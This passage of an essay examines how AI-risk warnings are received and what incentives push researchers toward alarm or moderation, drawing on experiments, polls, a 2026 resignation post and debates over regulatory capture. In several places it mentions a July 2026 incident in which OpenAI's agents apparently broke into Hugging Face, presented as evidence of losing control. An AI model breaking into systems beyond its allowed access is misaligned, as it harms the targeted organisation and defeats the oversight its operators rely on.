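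Some older forecasts do look bad. Around 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that by 2020, and probably around 2010, a small team at his own institute would build an AI that surpassed people. He was predicting a technology, not a disaster, but anyone who remembers the forecast has a reason to discount his sense of timing. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10^23 computing operations, including a requirement that developers withdraw any such model they could not prove trustworthy. Meta had already given away a model above that threshold, and no catastrophe followed. Proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster, but a legislator who remembers the proposal may not distinguish the two.

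*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, makes a bolder forecast that will soon be testable. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone around 2030.

When a forecast catastrophe doesn't happen, the forecaster should lose more trust the more confident she was. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that Lena, the invented researcher, is right about AI and a 50% chance that there is no danger at all. Lena says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, and 2030 passes safely. The listener should now put the chance that she was right at 47%, because she also thought a safe outcome was likely. If she had said 90%, it should fall to 9%. So a researcher who gives a date and a modest probability risks losing little trust with a listener who reasons this way, far less than if she had sounded certain.

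Real listeners are less forgiving, as NASA's scientists found in 1992 when the Arctic ozone hole they had warned might open did not. A warning can also look foolish because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Programmers spent years fixing software that stored the year as two digits, and when computers kept running on 1 January 2000, many people decided the "millennium bug" had been a panic over nothing.

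The evidence on false alarms in general is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A later survey in the southeastern states suggested that fears of public complacency might be overblown. People could see within hours whether a tornado had come, so neither study is strong evidence about warnings with no deadline.

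### After the letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. No lab paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed, launched his own AI company that July. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Neither text predicted a catastrophe by any date.

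Some of the reaction was openly contemptuous. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 Nature ran an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" and calling stories about existential risk fearmongering. A week later the Washington Post quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. But the subject had also reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, and that November Britain held its AI Safety Summit. Most of the public did not reject the extinction statement either. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a Rethink Priorities survey in which 26% disagreed with it.

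In 2023, some people in the field worried that their warnings had caught on too soon. If dangerous AI was decades away, then by 2028 the public would have used helpful chatbots for years and would remember the warnings as silly, just when officials most needed to act. They recommended saying clearly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive. Others replied that AI would keep doing startling things, so few people would think the worry had been foolish. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which favours the reply, although 2028 is still to come.

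The subject did fade from the news. Wilson complained in 2025 that journalists had covered the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman as a corporate drama rather than a story about risk. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's interview with Nate Soares, describes in its introduction how people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and "just stopped talking about the end of the world". Congress considered more than 150 AI bills in one two-year term and passed none, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

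People may have stopped paying attention to the warnings while still believing them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, but about 60% of people in various polls kept saying they were concerned about losing control of AI. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI in the question. The share who named AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in the first survey to 12% in the second, then to 24% in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* and 34% in a later update. The 24% survey had only 300 participants, but a doubling from 12% is too large to be chance if the earlier samples were similar.

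These figures suggest that the public did not feel cheated by the warnings of 2023. They don't measure what officials thought, and politicians' interest did decline.

### Do extreme voices taint moderate ones?

People who fear that extremists will taint their cause often point to groups such as PETA, whose stunts have given some people a low opinion of animal rights campaigners in general. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and they disagree about whether it hurts the moderates or makes them look reasonable.

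Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate. Participants first read about a campaign group. The researchers independently varied whether its aims and its tactics were moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included throwing stones and bottles at the cars of oil company employees. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

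The moderate group got more support when the other group had used radical tactics. In the climate experiment, average support was 73.2 on a 100-point scale, compared with 69.3 otherwise, and the difference was similar in the animal rights experiment. The effect is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly only about 54% of the time.

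Radical aims had almost no effect on support for the moderates. This is the more relevant result for AI, because MIRI's call for a worldwide halt is radical but its tactics are peaceful. By these results, the call should do little to help or hurt groups that ask for safety testing.

Blunt talk might still hurt the people who use it. In the animal rights experiment, radical aims cut support for the group that held them from 4.46 to 2.53, and radical tactics cut it from 3.94 to 2.99. The group lost about twice as much support for wanting to end all use of animals for food as for blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks in blood. A campaigner who calls for a halt may therefore lose some listeners herself, even if her moderate colleagues lose none.

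Other experiments only partly agree. For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States read invented newspaper articles about protests. In the British study a radical flank raised support for the moderates, but in the American one its only effect was to lower support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier set of three experiments, found that extreme tactics reduced support for the cause itself. Its list of such tactics included inflammatory rhetoric, which is closer to what AI campaigners do than stone-throwing is.

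Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may have favoured the moderates, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to see. The researchers also thought that opponents could erase the moderates' benefit by persuading the public that the two groups were really one. That is a serious problem for AI safety, where people who disagree sharply about the odds of catastrophe often share funders, employers and the label "doomer". All the participants were members of the public judging campaigners, so a minister deciding whom to invite back may react differently.

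### What experiments on warnings have found

A scientist can also lose credibility by recommending a policy. In a 2014 experiment published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Some versions of the post only described evidence, some called for action in general, and others backed a particular policy. One of the researchers explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that Wilson seemed just as credible when he called for action in general or for coal plants to cut their emissions. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants.

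This suggests that people care more about which policy a scientist supports than about whether he supports one. But Wilson was an older white man, which fits the stereotype of a scientist, and participants saw only one post. The researchers varied what he asked for, not how frightening he sounded, so they didn't test how people respond to a scientist who says that everyone may die.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested Nature's complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read headlines about harms such as bias or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity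 to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In one experiment, their readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result did not recur in a repeat with 4,800 people.

So the charge of distraction looks weak, at least for what ordinary readers worry about after seeing a few headlines. Officials and newspaper editors have limited time and might still give one subject less attention to make time for the other.

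Only one of these experiments varied how frightening a warning about AI was and measured whether people believed it. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes this experiment, a master's project at Oxford with 1,200 Americans. A control group read nothing, and the rest read one of three articles explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. One article dwelt on the danger, one stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

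Readers found the frightening article less credible, but it changed their minds the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were also the most willing to support a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not significant. Johanna warned that the project tested too many things at once, and with only one article for each tone, some other difference between the texts could explain the results.

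If the pattern is real, both sides of the argument about bluntness are partly right. A researcher who says frightening things loses some credibility, as the cautious expect, but may still persuade more people than a more guarded colleague. Whether she should be blunt would then depend on what she wants, because a harsher tone would help her argue for a pause but not for a regulator.

People can also believe a warning and do nothing about it. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a list of 18 and asked which was the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last of six themes. The team works partly for a foundation that wants more public action on AI, and accepts that the existential danger is real, so it had no obvious motive to play down the danger. But the test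 only ranked messages against one another, so a message could come last and still persuade people. The researchers also didn't ask whether the messages made people trust the speaker less.

None of these studies followed people long enough to test whether false warnings lead them to ignore a later true one, as the villagers do in the fable.

### The reaction in September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with earlier warnings from people leaving the labs. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, drew 6.1 million views when he resigned in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic drew about one million in February 2026. View counts include people who scrolled past or scoffed. Even so, Coxon's much higher count suggests that three years of warnings had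 not worn out the public's patience.

Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the government had mandatory safeguards and testing in place, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

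Cruz's change of position was the most surprising. He had tried to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate rejected the attempt 99 to 1. By 12 September he was co-sponsoring a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune. It would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block any model that posed a catastrophic risk, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. A warning about extinction had led to a bill written in the milder language that cautious advisers recommend. Both the blunt and the cautious camps could claim credit for it, though it had only been introduced and might not pass.

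The polls are harder to interpret because pollsters asked different questions. In late May and early June, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In September, Politico asked more than 2,000 adults whether there was at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and about two-thirds said yes. Both results could be accurate even if nobody had changed their mind, since many people think an outcome is moderately possible but not likely.

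Where pollsters repeated a question, they found less change than the headlines suggest. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Because those surveys were three years apart, Coxon may have had little to do with the rise.

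If worrying about extinction comes to look like a liberal opinion, some conservatives will reject the warnings for that reason. The parties had not split completely, though. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of destruction, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters.

A minority dismissed the warnings. In the Politico poll, 26% thought AI leaders talked about existential risk as a marketing stunt, and 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust may discredit Altman's warnings more than Coxon's, because people can distrust a chief executive and still believe a researcher who gave up shares to resign.

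### Words, messengers and incidents

Coxon's post differed from earlier warnings in several ways besides its plain wording. Sharma had written that "the world is in peril", and Leike that OpenAI's safety culture had given way to "shiny products". Neither phrase is as direct as Coxon's accusation that companies were gambling with people's lives. But blunt warnings had existed for years. Hinton had left Google in 2023 and, in interviews around the world, given odds of catastrophe as high as 20%, without a comparable response in Congress.

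The messengers were different too. Coxon was less senior than Hinton or Leike, but Evan Hubinger, who was still Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly backed him within hours and gave his own estimate. Support from someone that senior inside the company makes a warning much harder to dismiss as activist noise. The News International credits Hubinger's support for the political response, but its only evidence is the timing.

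Lichtenberg adds an explanation unrelated to extinction, which is that Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of respondents in one survey worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. Sharma resigned just as opinion was starting to change, while Coxon had an audience that already disliked the industry. Coxon's post may also have spread partly because it was already spreading, in what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, where a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Cascades can spread false claims as well as true ones, so the size of the response doesn't show that Coxon was right.

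The July break-in at Hugging Face probably mattered more than any of this. The best evidence comes from focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women that the research firm Engagious ran just before Coxon resigned. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the appeal to the three executives with an account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

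The comparison is rough, because Engagious does not give the number of participants and changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. It still suggests that conservatives rejected the July warning because of who gave it and because it lacked an example. A researcher in the same position could easily conclude that her language had been too strong and tone it down next time, although a concrete example would have served her better.

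Participants supported the firm's six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. An adviser who wants only those measures can avoid mentioning extinction without losing much support. None of the six would halt AI development, so the finding may not apply to campaigners who want a halt.

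## Are the rewards for alarm stronger than the pressures toward moderation?

Critics who think AI safety researchers exaggerate the danger also point to incentives. In their view, talk of extinction brings attention, donations and jobs, and helps the largest AI companies impress investors and hold back smaller rivals.

### The case that alarm pays

Andrew Ng, who said in 2015 that he worried about evil AI no more than about overpopulation on Mars, has since tried to explain why well-informed people warn of extinction. His Halloween letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, lists several direct rewards. A company can push governments to put heavy rules on its competitors, including those that give their models away. An entrepreneur can excite investors, because a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Frightening talk also brings cheap publicity and lets companies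 and legislators present themselves as saviours. Strict laws create customers for businesses that help AI developers comply with them, and Ng accused a prominent backer of California's SB 1047 of having that conflict of interest.

Ng also described how a moderate person could become an alarmist without planning to. She makes a mild remark about the dangers of AI and gets attention and praise, so her next remark is stronger. After a few steps she feels obliged to stay consistent with her earlier remarks. Dan Hendrycks, whose p(doom) rose from about 20% to above 80% in two years, could fit this description, but he may instead have changed his mind because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out during those years. The wish to be consistent would also make it hard for someone who began by mocking the danger to take it seriously later.

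Jobs and donations probably have a steadier effect than praise. If researchers learned tomorrow that the chance of catastrophe was one in a million, MIRI would lose its reason to exist and its donors would stop giving, but Anthropic could still sell its chatbot. So if Lena, the invented researcher, works at a nonprofit like MIRI, her salary depends on donors believing the risk is high.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, which anyone can download and change, argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, in September 2026 that "fear sells". He was responding to the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation. He thought Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of lab employees shared his views. But he thought many of them, especially at Anthropic, were out of touch with everyone else and worked with "a religious energy" that distorted their forecasts. Many had bet on AI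 early and been right repeatedly, which he believed had made them too confident that AI would soon improve itself at enormous speed. Lambert considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he took the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological disasters seriously.

This argument is harder to answer than Ng's because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. A researcher may become more frightened than the evidence justifies if all their colleagues are frightened, or too calm if they are all calm. But Lambert's evidence is his own impression and that of friends outside the two leading labs. Company leaders' forecasts of AI progress have also held up better than most people's, so it's hard to believe the labs are badly out of touch about the technology itself. A reader replied to Lambert that the Hugging Face break-in had already shown a serious risk of losing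 control, without any runaway self-improvement.

Lambert's account suggests that alarming claims have not always been rewarded. He wrote that earlier warnings went almost unnoticed because people weren't receptive to them until the events of 2026. He also wrote that nobody, including Coxon, had expected the post to spread so far. Because Coxon didn't expect that attention, it can't explain why he spoke out, though it may tempt others to resign publicly.

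Organised campaigners may strengthen the temptation toward alarm. The Wall Street Journal had Coxon's story in advance, and Lambert suspected that Coxon had also asked advocacy groups to spread his post, and called this normal practice. An employee who resigned to say that the danger was small would have no such network, but she would hardly need one, because the companies' large communications departments already make reassuring statements every day.

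If campaigners only wanted the biggest possible audience, they would probably talk about something other than extinction. Blockchain.News' *Andrew Ng Warns of Anti-AI Messaging Tactics* (2026) summarises a later letter in which Ng discussed a British study of messages about AI, which he saw as a sign that an anti-AI coalition was testing alarmist stories. In the study, claims about extinction did worse than messages about warfare, the environment, job losses and children's safety, so campaigners who keep making them probably believe them, or depend on donors who do.

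### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means getting a regulator to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. Sacks blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought was damaging startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

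Sacks repeated the charge after 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the labs. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Sacks's argument that these are fixed costs, which big labs can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. If the rules cost every company $10 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, while a startup with $20 million would spend half.

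The argument fails if the rules don't cover the startup. Under a law like SB 53, which covers only the developers of very large models, the startup would pay nothing. Sacks still has some reason to worry, because safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Legislators who took that danger seriously would want to cover smaller companies too.

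Sacks had made a stronger argument in September, when Amodei and Sam Altman first called for a slowdown. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Labs in a race spend heavily for fear of falling behind. If they all slowed down together, each could save money without losing customers to the others, so an executive might want a joint slowdown even if she thought AI was safe. Sacks also objected to an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets people sue over harmful products. Some on the left share part of this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want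 to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Other parts of Amodei's plan would hurt Anthropic, his own company. He wants a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a new model to develop the next one, which would slow a leading lab such as Anthropic just when its new model gave it an advantage. He also wants the government to be able to block training or releases. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. A company could accept these setbacks in order to gain a cartel, but they would be large, and eleven weeks after the first appeal Congress had passed no law.

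### What other technology executives say

If frightening talk about AI were good for business, many more executives would do it. For years most heads of large technology companies played the danger down. Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that it was overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that labs use for training, compared AI to a microwave oven. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to bring about regulation.

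This is good evidence that the industry as a whole was not running a scare campaign, but weaker evidence about the few labs that did warn of extinction. Microsoft and Amazon already had huge businesses selling dependable products to other companies, while a young lab that needed billions of dollars from investors had more to gain from seeming to build something world-changing.

Altman's record doesn't fit the marketing theory well. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, when ChatGPT was a worldwide success, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and the only danger he mentioned in an essay the following September was disruption to jobs. So his warnings became milder as his company had more to sell. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into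 Hugging Face, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". A cynic could still argue that the early warnings helped a new nonprofit attract donors and staff, and that the latest ones support a request for joint limits.

Warnings now also draw political criticism. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House advisers complained in October that AI leaders had turned a complicated debate into a moral panic. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Sacks had told CBS in September, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Five weeks after Curi's article, Amodei and Altman both talked about catastrophe again. An executive who mainly wanted to please the administration would have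 stopped by then.

Ng accepts that people's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies. The critics have interests of their own. Ng and Lambert both support open models, which strict safety rules could restrict, and Lambert wrote that he felt "particularly exposed". Sacks made his career investing in the kind of company he wants to protect. Their arguments still need an answer, as do those of a researcher who holds Anthropic shares.

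### Which pressure is larger in each role?

The side favoring moderation has far more money. Coefficient Giving has put $205 million into AI safety since January 2024. At Anthropic's offering price, that would buy the unvested shares of about 250 of the company's roughly 5,000 employees, if each held 10,000 as Lena did in the earlier example.

A machine-learning engineer who joins a nonprofit that warns of serious AI risk usually gives up money. If the nonprofit closed, a lab would probably hire her, so she has less reason to exaggerate than someone who can't easily find other work, such as a campaign organiser. Some pressure remains, because she may want her colleagues' respect, and they may respect her less if she starts to think the danger is small.

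| Role | Larger pressure | How sure one can be | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employee | Moderation about her own lab; unclear on the odds of catastrophe | Fairly sure about the first | OpenAI's exit papers; Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%", which drew no known penalty |
| Outside evaluator | Moderation, probably mild | Fairly sure of the direction, not the size | The August investigators' admission that relations with labs affected their judgement |
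| University researcher | Moderation until about 2022; unclear now | Fairly sure about the past | Hendrycks's explanation of why his 2021 paper left out existential risk |
| Policy adviser | Moderation, weaker since mid-2026 | Moderately sure | Advisers' accounts of avoiding words such as "extinction" |
| Campaigner | Alarm | Fairly sure of the direction, not the size | Donors and supporters who already fear catastrophe |
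| Independent writer | Away from the middle, in either direction | Unsure | Theory of forecasting contests; Ng's and Lambert's observations |

The lab employee's row has two answers because her contract and shares discourage her from criticising the company but hardly affect what she says about AI in general. At Anthropic, her colleagues and chief executive may even encourage her to sound worried, while an employee of Meta has more reason to give a low estimate of the risk.

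Evaluators face both pressures too. METR depends on the labs for access and on donors who think the labs' models may be dangerous. Its work has the most value if the danger is serious but measurable, so it would have reason to avoid calling the danger either tiny or hopeless. Sacks also questioned METR's independence while arguing against the regulation that Anthropic wanted, so METR has critics on both sides.

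Campaigners have to keep politicians willing to meet them, which discourages the wildest claims, but their funders mostly want the alarm raised. Some staff at funders are at least as worried as the campaigners. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, as lukeprog, that since 2010 he had privately expected almost everyone to die or lose power if anyone built superintelligence under current conditions. He didn't think social pressure was the main reason he sounded different from Eliezer Yudkowsky. An applicant who has read that post has little reason to sound calm in a grant proposal. Yudkowsky and a few others were worried long before there were large grants for work on the risk, so the funders' views don't show that money created the alarm.

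An independent writer's incentives are most like those of a forecaster in a contest, who gains most by being right when others are wrong. Readers have little use for a newsletter that agrees with all the others, and both predictions of doom and mockery of them attract audiences. These incentives could make the most outspoken writers on each side less reliable than their intelligence would suggest.

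The pressure toward moderation seems strongest on the people with the best information. Lab staff, evaluators and advisers see unreleased models or meet officials, and they can lose that access. Campaigners and writers can speak more freely but usually know less about the newest systems. Even if the rewards for alarm were as strong as the pressure toward moderation across the field, a reader would hear the alarm mostly from people who can't cite the private evidence for it.

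### What people say when they change roles

If a job changes what people say, their statements should change when they leave it. Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known example of such a change. In late March 2023, while he still worked at Google, a television interviewer asked him about the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He joked that it was somewhere between zero and 100%, then answered, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." On 1 May the New York Times reported his resignation. Within weeks he said there was "a significant chance", according to The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, and he later put the chance at 10% to 20%.

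Hinton said he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business, but "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that" (Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*). He seems to have held back out of consideration for an employer he respected rather than for money, since Google had bought his company for $44 million a decade earlier and he was about to retire. After leaving, he insisted that Google had acted very responsibly, and he corrected the New York Times for implying that he had left to criticise the company.

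But Hinton's opinion had also changed. He told The Spectator that he had more or less ignored the threat of extinction before, and he told another interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. By the March interview he had already shortened his forecast for general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to 20 or less. In December 2025 he said that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had chosen only the timing so that he could speak freely (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). His case is good evidence that a job can stop someone from campaigning, but poor evidence that his job lowered his estimate of the risk, because his employer, his opinion and the public's interest in AI all changed in the same spring.

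Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's leaders for six years on preparing for AGI. When he left, he said that the company's limits on what he could publish had "become too much" and that working there had biased his research, according to Business Insider. Few people who leave a lab admit that the job affected their thinking, though most complain about what they couldn't say. Brundage's remark deserves more weight because it was partly a criticism of himself.

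Steven Adler left OpenAI late in 2024 after four years there, then called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab had a solution to AI alignment (Fortune, 2025). Hubinger wrote much the same about Anthropic in 2026 while still working there, so either Anthropic let its staff speak more frankly than OpenAI did or the events of that year had made it easier to speak frankly everywhere.

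People who move from safety funders to AI companies have not obviously become calmer about risk. Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. In an interview recorded there in July 2025, he still said that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, and he gave roughly even odds that things would go well if it stayed that reckless. Joe Carlsmith, who had raised his risk estimate from 5% to more than 10%, made the same move that autumn. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he disclosed that Anthropic's communications staff had seen the post before he published it. He also acknowledged that his shares could distort his incentives, and planned his finances so that he could bear to lose them. Both men were too prominent for Anthropic to expect them to stay silent, and a less famous recruit might have felt less free to speak.

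These comparisons can't separate the effect of leaving a job from the fear that made some people leave it. Most people who left had also never published an estimate while they were employed, so there is no earlier estimate to compare with their later views. Journalists report dramatic resignations, but they rarely cover a researcher who moves from a lab to a university without changing her opinion.

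Resignations can also change what a lab's staff say as a group without changing anyone's mind. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 OpenAI employees working on AGI safety, only about 16 were left by that August. He thought those who left had been "individually giving up". If the 14 who left put the risk at 40% on average and the 16 who stayed put it at 10%, the average estimate among the safety staff would have fallen from 24% to 10%, and the average at the nonprofits that hired the former staff would probably have risen.

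### Cancelling on average and driving groups apart

The two sets of pressures could cancel out across the field and still distort almost everything researchers say. Suppose ten researchers would each put the risk at 20% if nobody influenced them. Five work at labs and say 10%, and five work for campaign groups and say 30%. The average is still 20%, but each researcher's stated estimate is ten points away from the one they would have given without influence.

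A minister who hears from only one of the ten will be misled, whichever one it is. If he invites eight lab researchers and two campaigners, because the labs have more staff and better offices in the capital, their average estimate will be 14%. Knowing that the pressures cancel out won't help him much, because he needs to know how far each speaker has moved from their real estimate, and in which direction. He can't work that out from the estimates he hears, since five researchers who sincerely believed 10% and five who sincerely believed 30% would have given him the same ones.

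Pressures on the same person don't necessarily cancel out either. Suppose Lena works at Anthropic, privately puts the risk at 20%, and knows of a safety test that went badly. Her frightened colleagues lead her to say 30%, and her contract leads her to say nothing about the test. She has overstated the danger of AI in general but understated what she knows about her own company, and the minister would have learned more from the test than from her number.

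There are some signs that the pressures drive groups apart. Superforecasters, machine-learning researchers and safety specialists give widely different estimates, which is consistent with this, although selection explains much of the difference and nobody has measured how much the groups then change their members' views. Lambert thought the reaction to Coxon had pushed the acceptable views in the AI community toward the extremes. He expected more people who want faster AI development to dismiss safety altogether, and he found it increasingly hard to hold his own position, that AI is dangerous but won't cause extinction. If he is right, some people who sincerely hold moderate views will also start to keep quiet, because each side will assume they belong to the other.
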